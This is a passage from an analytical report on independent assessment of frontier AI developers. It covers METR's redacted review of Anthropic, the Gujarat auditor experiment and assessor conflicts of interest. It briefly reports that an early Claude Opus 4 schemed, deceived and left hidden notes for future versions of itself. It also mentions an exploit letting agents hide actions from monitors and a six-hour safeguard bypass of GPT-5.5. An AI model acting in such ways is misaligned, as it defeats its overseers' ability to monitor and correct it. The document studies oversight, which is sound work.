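Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. In an explanation reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still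 weighing the pros and cons.

His argument is persuasive for this subject in particular, because an account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might teach a competitor much more about building a capable model than an account of a faulty monitor would. It is less persuasive for the size of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. A competitor couldn't copy Anthropic's methods from a number alone, although METR may not have been able to justify the number without the details behind it.

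Nobody outside Anthropic can separate McCandlish's two reasons, because a fact that would help competitors go faster is also one that Anthropic profits from keeping secret. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then read the full report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, as long as nobody leaked it.

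### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, made a general case for publishing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives her own views, not METR's. She thinks it is premature to speak of "auditing" AI developers, because an auditor needs a definite claim and a settled way to check it, and neither exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. For example, companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

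Cotra concludes that outside investigators should behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

Published evidence would also help developers learn from each other. Cotra says researchers at AI companies already read their competitors' reports for practical ideas about monitoring and alignment, but find too little detail to reproduce the work. Sharing such details privately is difficult for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, could help set standards if they had the same facts. A weak or overly friendly assessor would also be easier to spot if everyone could see how it reached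 its conclusions.

She admits that perfect openness is impossible. The published investigation of the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods, but the team didn't share its code or the instructions it gave its AI analysts. METR's November assessment fell well short of her standard, and METR itself said the assessment did not achieve transparency of evidence.

Cotra and McCandlish disagree less than they seem to. She wants competitors to be able to copy each other's safety methods, while he fears that they will copy whatever makes research faster. Her case for publishing evidence is very strong when the evidence concerns monitors, incidents and tests of alignment. It is harder to apply to research acceleration, because evidence of the danger may also show competitors how to speed up their own research. But acceleration is one of the subjects on which the public most needs reliable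 evidence, because it affects how much time is left to prepare for everything else.

### The case for confidentiality

Confidentiality can make an assessor's conclusions more accurate. Anthropic gave METR data on its staff, spending and research methods knowing that it could keep the details unpublished. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shared less. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more detailed data, so an assessment based on the first batch would have been more likely to be wrong, although readers could have checked it more easily.

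Secrecy also helps people speak frankly. An engineer who expects to be quoted in a public report will choose her words carefully or avoid the assessor. She may be more willing to admit that a safeguard often fails if she knows that the problem will be fixed without being publicized. METR has more reason than most to want freedom to publish, but it also thinks it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence.

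The case for restricting publication is even stronger for security flaws. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the assessors found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing instructions for it before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. Publication also can't be undone, and it would make a method that one developer uses carefully available to all its competitors, including those with worse safeguards.

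Redactions can also be harmless. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the five passages that Anthropic planned to withhold. It judged that disclosing any of them would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected the label on one passage, which Anthropic had marked as intellectual property but which was only commercially sensitive. The review gave readers an independent opinion on the redactions without revealing the withheld text.

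These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but they rarely justify hiding that something is missing. Anthropic revealed no research method by letting METR disclose that most of its best evidence was missing. The security argument also weakens with time. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. If the patches work, OpenAI could now let the assessors publish much more of the 61 pages.

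## Can an assessor stay independent of a company it depends on?

An assessor that is free to publish may still go easy on a company it needs. Assessors can depend on developers for fees, other business, jobs, shares and access. An assessment involves dozens of judgement calls, such as how long to keep testing or whether to call a flaw "significant" or "minor", and an assessor can make each of them in good faith while still consistently favouring the company.

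### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, pays the non-profit Marrick a fee that makes up 40% of Marrick's income. Marrick's director knows the contract comes up for renewal in March. When a test gives an ambiguous result, she accepts the milder reading and doesn't pay for two more days of testing, though nobody at Halden has asked for a favourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC the worry is whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

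When an assessor does other business with the same client, staff who have nothing to do with the assessment gain a stake in its result. If Marrick also helped banks to install Halden's model, the staff who run that business would dread a critical report. They might reasonably ask the testers to recheck their evidence, but they would never ask this about a favourable report, so critical findings would have to pass more checks.

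The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. But we can't infer from one case how often consulting fees change an audit.

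An assessor's staff can have their own ties to a developer. Assessors recruit from AI developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer usually can't sell their shares for some time. If a Marrick tester still owns $2 million of Halden shares, a finding that delays a launch and lowers the share price by 5% could cost her $100,000. A colleague who owns no shares but hopes to work at Halden one day also has a reason to stay friendly with the company.

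Access is the hardest dependence to remove, because even an assessor that takes no money from the company needs its permission to get in. To keep that access, the assessor may object only to the most serious problem and let several smaller ones go.

Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that even honest auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, telling assessors to be honest won't help much, but changing their incentives might.

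### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

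The court had foreseen some of these problems. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could decertify auditors for false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and prices suggest that many did. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

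Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to try a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a random half of the plants they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
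2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

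The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors, to compare reports with reality under both systems.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as legal. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors put 73% of their soot and dust readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the engineers' readings fell.

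The four changes cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than 1.5 times over.

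A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. The researchers tentatively estimate the net benefit to society at $6,000 per plant.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped. The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have achieved much. On average it didn't cover the extra cost of taking proper measurements, so an unchecked auditor would have made more money by continuing to invent readings.

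### What carries over to AI

The honesty of the firms that worked under both systems depended on who had chosen and paid them, which should worry anyone who trusts an AI assessor because of its good name. The problem extends beyond cheap audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

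Re-checking is harder in AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a boiler again ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team can also repeat some AI tests, such as a set of hacking exercises on the same version of a model. But METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a second team would also have had to decide how to count it. For a claim such as "this model is unlikely to sabotage its developer", there is no correct measurement to compare with, so nobody could pay assessors for accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat.

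Random assignment needs plenty of auditors who can do each other's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while frontier AI has a handful of assessors with different specialities. A biosecurity group, for example, would be little use for judging a system that monitors AI agents. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first spend time learning a client's books, and a frontier developer's training systems surely take longer to learn than a dye works.

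The experiment didn't help with plants that filed no audit, about three in ten in a given year under either arrangement. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others chose to risk a penalty. Better incentives for assessors likewise wouldn't help with an AI developer that doesn't let them in.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work with the consulting firm Accenture that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. Apart from any fee, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

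Anthropic admits that it would prefer assessment to be funded from pooled or government sources in the long term, as it had already proposed in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that it is awkward to announce this preference and the current arrangement together. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and no such fund exists. That is reasonable, although a company planning to spend $1 billion could presumably have put some of it into a fund that someone else controlled.

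The commercial ties between the companies probably matter more than the fee. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use its coding tool, in what was then its largest deployment. The companies also planned joint products for banks, healthcare companies and governments. If Accenture's testers found that Claude often misled users, they would be criticising a product their colleagues sell.

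Accenture has some protection that a small non-profit lacks, because Anthropic would find it painful to lose such a large and important sales partner over a critical report. Accenture also works with other developers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that it announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The assessment agreement is non-exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. These arrangements make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on the whole industry, so it would have little commercial reason to welcome a finding that businesses should slow their adoption of AI.

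Faculty, the AI business that leads the work, has useful experience from working with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. That work began before Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the company, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Faculty has far more commercial ties to Anthropic as part of Accenture than it would have had if it had stayed independent.

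### The open letter on independence

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded assessors. Their minimum terms, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers should not own or govern an assessor or have other significant commercial business with it, and that an assessor should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

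The number of signatories later passed 200. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories also want assessors to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They suggest that developers admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

Accenture appears to fail the test on other business, as Tom's Guide suggests, because a joint group with 30,000 trained staff is significant by any ordinary standard. Some of the signatories are evaluators, so they have an interest in terms that would exclude a large competitor. But the rule makes sense whoever benefits from it, and similar rules have applied to American financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit.

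The letter's term on payment is weaker. It allows an ordinary flat fee, but a client can make the next contract depend on the findings without putting that condition in writing. Marrick's director in the earlier example would comply fully and still be thinking about the next contract in March.

A strict ban on other business would also reach well beyond Accenture. Deloitte and PwC, two of the world's largest accounting firms, belong to Anthropic's network of consulting partners, so some of the firms with the most auditing experience also help other companies adopt Claude. They would have to choose between auditing and consulting, and consulting is probably the bigger market for now.

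### METR's donors

METR can assess AI developers without charging them because donors fund its work. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. According to METR, the roughly $71 million donors committed in 2026 will pay for work that includes testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

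METR used free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. The credits went only towards the work, and METR could have paid for the computing from its donations. A poorer assessor couldn't have, so free credits would be one more thing the developer could withdraw.

The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern is legitimate in principle. A donor with a stake in Anthropic, for example, might want its models judged safe and its rivals' models judged dangerous.

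METR's published work gives some reason to doubt that these ties have made it lenient. Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any assessor only five months after METR harshly reviewed the company's claims about automated research, so at least one developer tolerated serious criticism. But nobody outside METR can know what its staff decided to leave out.

A company can also influence the wording of a report even if it doesn't pay the assessor. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

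### Goodfire as a possible purchase

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four organisations it later invited to assess its models. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell.

Turning down that much money strongly suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence. Still, few buyers could pay such a price, and owners who might later want to sell have a reason to stay on good terms with those buyers. A list of fees wouldn't reveal this tie, and a ban on ownership by developers would apply only after a sale. The tie matters less at present because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it would matter a great deal if insurers or governments began to rely on Goodfire's reports.

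Investors can also free an assessor from relying on developers' fees for a while. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. Its investors will eventually expect profits. The company will have a good reason to be accurate if those profits come from businesses choosing between models, but it will face the same pressure as the Gujarat auditors if they come from the developers it ranks.

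### Who should pay and who should choose?

Each of the main remedies deals with some kinds of dependence and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Fees | Other business | Staff and shares | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Removes them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A pooled levy, with the fund choosing the assessor | Breaks the link to any one developer | No effect without a separate rule | No effect without a separate rule | Helps only if contributors must admit whoever the fund sends |
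| Assignment by a regulator | Removes the developer's choice; central payment must be added | No effect without a separate rule | No effect without a separate rule | Removes the dependence if the developer can't refuse |
| A ban on other business | No effect | Removes it | No effect | No effect |

Philanthropic funding has the advantage of being available already. In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie called it too unpredictable and too small to support a whole field of assessors. METR's fundraising success since then suggests that they underestimated how much one well-known organisation could raise. But less famous assessors may not attract such donors, and any donor can lose interest.

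Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company spending $20 billion would pay $10 million. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and those working with a single company would rotate after a set period. The proposal copies two of the Gujarat changes fairly closely, paying assessors centrally and no longer letting clients choose them.

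The fund's weak point is how it would start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the companies together and provide the initial money. The developers would then have a large say in the rules, and any of them could stop paying if it disliked the assessor it got. A law could make the levy compulsory. Siegel-Singh proposes that governments contribute too, which might make the fund less dependent on the industry's goodwill.

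Having a regulator assign assessors comes closest to the experiment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, more modestly proposes that the government license them. He told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors who need developers' money might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but licensing alone wouldn't prevent it. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified, and they still invented readings because the plants could choose which auditor to hire.

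Without waiting for a law, developers could have two assessors with different funders answer the same question separately, which would make a softened finding easier to spot. This would be a rough substitute for the engineers' visits in Gujarat. It would also respond to a concern of Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded assessors but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Because a second assessment would require scarce staff, it makes sense only for the most important claims.

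### Can an assessor be too independent?

An assessor with no ties to developers may never gain access to them, and may not know where to look if it does. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which logs tend to be incomplete and which explanations sound too neat. In their guidelines on AI evaluation, Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity. A small body would struggle to assemble such a team if it turned down everyone with industry ties.

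This is a good argument for hiring former employees of developers. Assessors can manage the conflict by keeping a recruit off any assessment of a company whose shares she still owns. It is a much weaker argument for letting assessors do other business with developers. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how large organisations use AI, but an assessor can learn that by interviewing those organisations, without selling Claude to them.

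A developer that can refuse assessors can always choose the friendliest one available. Needing an invitation therefore limits how independent assessors can be as a group, even if each behaves well. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem because plants in the new system had to use the auditor they were assigned.

### When the name reassures more than the work

A developer also benefits from being able to name a trusted assessor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries that companies will commission tests to reassure the public rather than to find problems. An honest assessor could unknowingly help them do this if it answers a narrow question well and the company's customers draw a much broader conclusion.

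Assessors try to prevent this with disclaimers. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could speed up AI research and development. It states that it does not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. METR had attached a broader warning to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. These warnings are clear, but they are in METR's own documents, so a customer who hears only that METR tested a model before release may assume METR found it safe.

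In Gujarat, the bad audits probably misled few of the people involved. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the system produced unreliable information, and the Board's reviews of the reports were mostly a formality. An AI company's customers lack this inside knowledge. They are also more likely to trust an assessor that refuses fees, even about things it never tested.

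Developers could help by stating the limits of an assessment whenever they mention it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could say in one sentence that METR, which was unpaid, tested whether the model could speed up AI research but not whether it behaves as Anthropic intends.

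## When do an assessor's findings change what a developer does?

Outsiders often can't tell whether an assessor's findings changed what a developer did. Suppose an assessor tells a developer on Monday that a safeguard fails, and the developer fixes it on Friday. The developer's engineers may have found the same fault a week earlier and already been working on a repair. A company may also credit an assessor with a decision it made for other reasons. For example, it might tell investors that its assessor advised a delay because that sounds better than saying the model wasn't ready.

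The public record exaggerates some of the influence assessors have, and it misses influence that leaves no trace. For example, an engineer who hears about a weakness over lunch may fix it that afternoon, and a team that expects an assessor next month may drop a risky design before anyone can criticise it.

### What would count as evidence

To judge whether a finding changed a company's decision, an outsider needs at least a dated finding, the company's public response and a decision that changed afterwards. Knowing what the company had planned before it received the finding also helps a great deal. If a launch plan dated 1 May keeps the old safeguard, the assessor reports a fault on 3 May, and the company launches with a new safeguard on 8 May, the assessor very probably caused the change. Developers seldom publish such plans.

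An outsider may have to guess how many of the faults that assessors report the developer would have found by itself. If its staff would have found six out of ten, then only four of every ten fixes made after those reports happened because of the assessors.

Small changes are easier to trace than large ones. For example, OpenAI published which outside recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted, so readers can check each one. Those changes improved how OpenAI estimated the model's dangers, but it is much harder to tell whether they affected the decision to release it.

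METR has found another way to record what its reviews change. It reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that it received on 3 March. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed. This is fairly good evidence that an assessor can improve a developer's written argument. But Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and improving the argument about a model doesn't make the model safer.

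### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The model left hidden notes for future versions of itself, for example. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. The instructions in Apollo's tests had invited such scheming, and Apollo thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice.

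Anthropic itself published the advice in the safety report that accompanied the launch. It had some reason to expect credit for this, since Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing reports of this kind (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's assessor advised against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic released a later version, which had received more training, so it did not overrule that advice. Anthropic said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and that it had since largely corrected the problem.

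Anthropic changed the model between Apollo's finding and the release, but its staff already knew about the problem and would probably have worked on it without Apollo. Apollo's blunt advice may have made the work more urgent, though nothing public shows this. Apollo didn't test the final version, so it couldn't tell the public whether its objection still applied. Its advice against internal use is even harder to follow up, because a company can run an early model on its own systems for weeks without any outsider knowing.

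### The safeguard failure in GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute had a clearer effect on OpenAI in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5. The institute judged it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public, but OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users.

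The institute's experts took six hours to find a general way around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said that it then fixed the problem, and that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber bypass they had verified. The institute couldn't confirm the fix because it couldn't test the final version properly.

The institute very likely caused a change, because the fault was specific and OpenAI described a fix for it. OpenAI's other testers might have found the same fault in time, but an expert search that finds it first, in six hours, is still valuable. There is much less evidence that the change was good enough. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that it was. He adds that the model might be perfectly safe, since OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

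The experts had beaten the first version in six hours, so a second test of the same length would have given OpenAI's claim some independent support if they had failed to beat the new one. As far as the public record shows, the institute's finding changed a safeguard but not the decision to release the model, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for a retest.

### METR and Anthropic's early-warning threshold

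Anthropic's policy is to take extra precautions once AI dramatically speeds up its research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

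METR had been pressing Anthropic on this subject since the spring. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey and asked for a better one, as well as other evidence that would reveal progress earlier. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of 16 people. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

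Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. Anthropic had also begun using leading indicators, which are signs of acceleration that appear before test scores rise. Both changes fit METR's criticisms, but Anthropic was seeing its own research speed up and might have made them anyway.

The August report led to a new disagreement. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

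METR published its conclusion on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, said she had read her colleagues' wider assessment of research at Anthropic and thought the company had since crossed the threshold.

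Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, which it had already revised once:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR did |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
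| 5 November | METR published its review, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to METR's wider assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met |

The last two statements can both be true, because Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. It therefore didn't concede METR's point about July. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who didn't read the prospectus could easily have missed the change.

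McCandlish, whom NDTV identifies as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the company's compliance with its policy.

METR probably deserves some credit for the determination. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold. METR could still have influenced that warning, because Anthropic had to read METR's work beforehand to decide what to redact. But Anthropic was looking at the same data, and it had another strong reason to be careful, because investors may sue a company that plays down a known risk while selling shares. A reader of the filings can't separate these causes, and even the people who wrote them might struggle to.

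It is also unclear what Anthropic will do differently. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic has also made a much bigger decision, delaying the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard first. METR's findings may have strengthened the case for the delay, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, so the delay is weak evidence of METR's influence.

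### A safety board that can't give orders

Since 1967, the US National Transportation Safety Board has been making recommendations it can't enforce. It investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can subpoena records and witnesses, which gives it far more power to gather evidence than any AI assessor has. But it can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. Those powers belong largely to the Department of Transportation and its agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

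The Board addresses each recommendation to a specific recipient and asks for a specific action. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board publishes the recommendations and replies. It also grades each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and can keep a recommendation open for decades while it waits for action.

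The Board reports that recipients have acted acceptably on a little over 80% of the recommendations it has closed, and the rate has been around that level for a long time. This is impressive for a body that can't give orders, but the rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. If the Board had made 100 recommendations and closed 60 of them, 48 after acceptable action, the rate would be 80% even though fewer than half of all its recommendations had led to acceptable action so far. The Board also judges whether each action is acceptable, and it may avoid recommending changes it has no hope of getting.

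Even when a regulator quickly follows a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, it can be unclear whether the recommendation caused the change. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport outside Washington, killing 67 people. On 11 March the Board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to keep helicopters off part of a nearby route whenever airliners were using certain runways. The FAA announced permanent restrictions within days. But it had temporarily restricted helicopters there soon after the crash, so the Board may only have sped up a decision that was already likely.

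At the other extreme, the Board began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways took until the end of 2020 to finish installing them. The Board's persistence meant that Congress had a well-known remedy available when it decided to act, but it didn't get the systems installed in time to prevent the Chatsworth collision.

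AI assessors could fairly easily copy the Board's public list and its 90-day deadline, but they would still lack a regulator to send their recommendations to, which probably matters more than the deadline. When the Board persuades the FAA, the FAA can force every airline to comply. An AI assessor usually has to persuade the company whose product would be delayed, and if the company refuses, often nobody else has the power to act.

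### Which features seem to matter?

The best-supported lesson is that a finding should reach the developer before the decision it bears on. The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI changed a safeguard. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 after the release, so its review could improve the argument but not affect the launch. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the assessors were doing different work. But the lesson makes sense, since a company can fix a model far more cheaply before customers depend on it. The GPT-5.5 case also suggests that findings need to arrive early enough for a second test.

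Some evidence favors making specific requests. OpenAI could adopt or decline the gpt-oss recommendations one at a time, and Anthropic began using the kind of early evidence that METR had asked for. However, specific requests are often easy to grant. A developer will more readily add ten people to a survey than postpone a launch by two months, so a high acceptance rate may show only that the assessor asked for little. Specific requests are also easier to track, so they look more influential than a general warning that gradually changes executives' minds.

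A public record clearly helps outsiders see when an assessor has influenced a developer. Without Anthropic's safety report, for example, few people would know that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. It is plausible, but mostly unproven, that publicity also makes a company more likely to act. Executives presumably dislike leaving a serious warning unanswered in public, and the Board's record fits that idea. But the Board also has skilled investigators, decades of prestige and the attention that follows a fatal crash, so we can't tell from its acceptance rate how much the public list adds.

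The case for requiring a named person to reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A duty like the Secretary of Transportation's stops a recommendation from getting lost in a large organisation, but the Secretary can still refuse it. McCandlish answered METR on the day it published without any such duty, and Anthropic had obvious reasons to respond while it was seeking investment. A duty to reply would matter more for a finding the press had not noticed. OpenAI, for instance, might have had to explain in writing, by a fixed date, why it launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the repaired safeguard.

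## How do private assessors gain authority without a law behind them?

A private assessor can't fine a company or close its plant, but the company can still suffer for ignoring its verdict if others act on it. An insurer can refuse cover, other firms in the industry can put pressure on the company's executives, large customers can buy elsewhere, and a regulator can start asking questions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, has had the support of insurers, other firms in the industry and the regulator, but not of customers. It has no legal power over its members, yet it helped end the careers of two executives who resisted its advice.

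### How American utilities came to inspect each other

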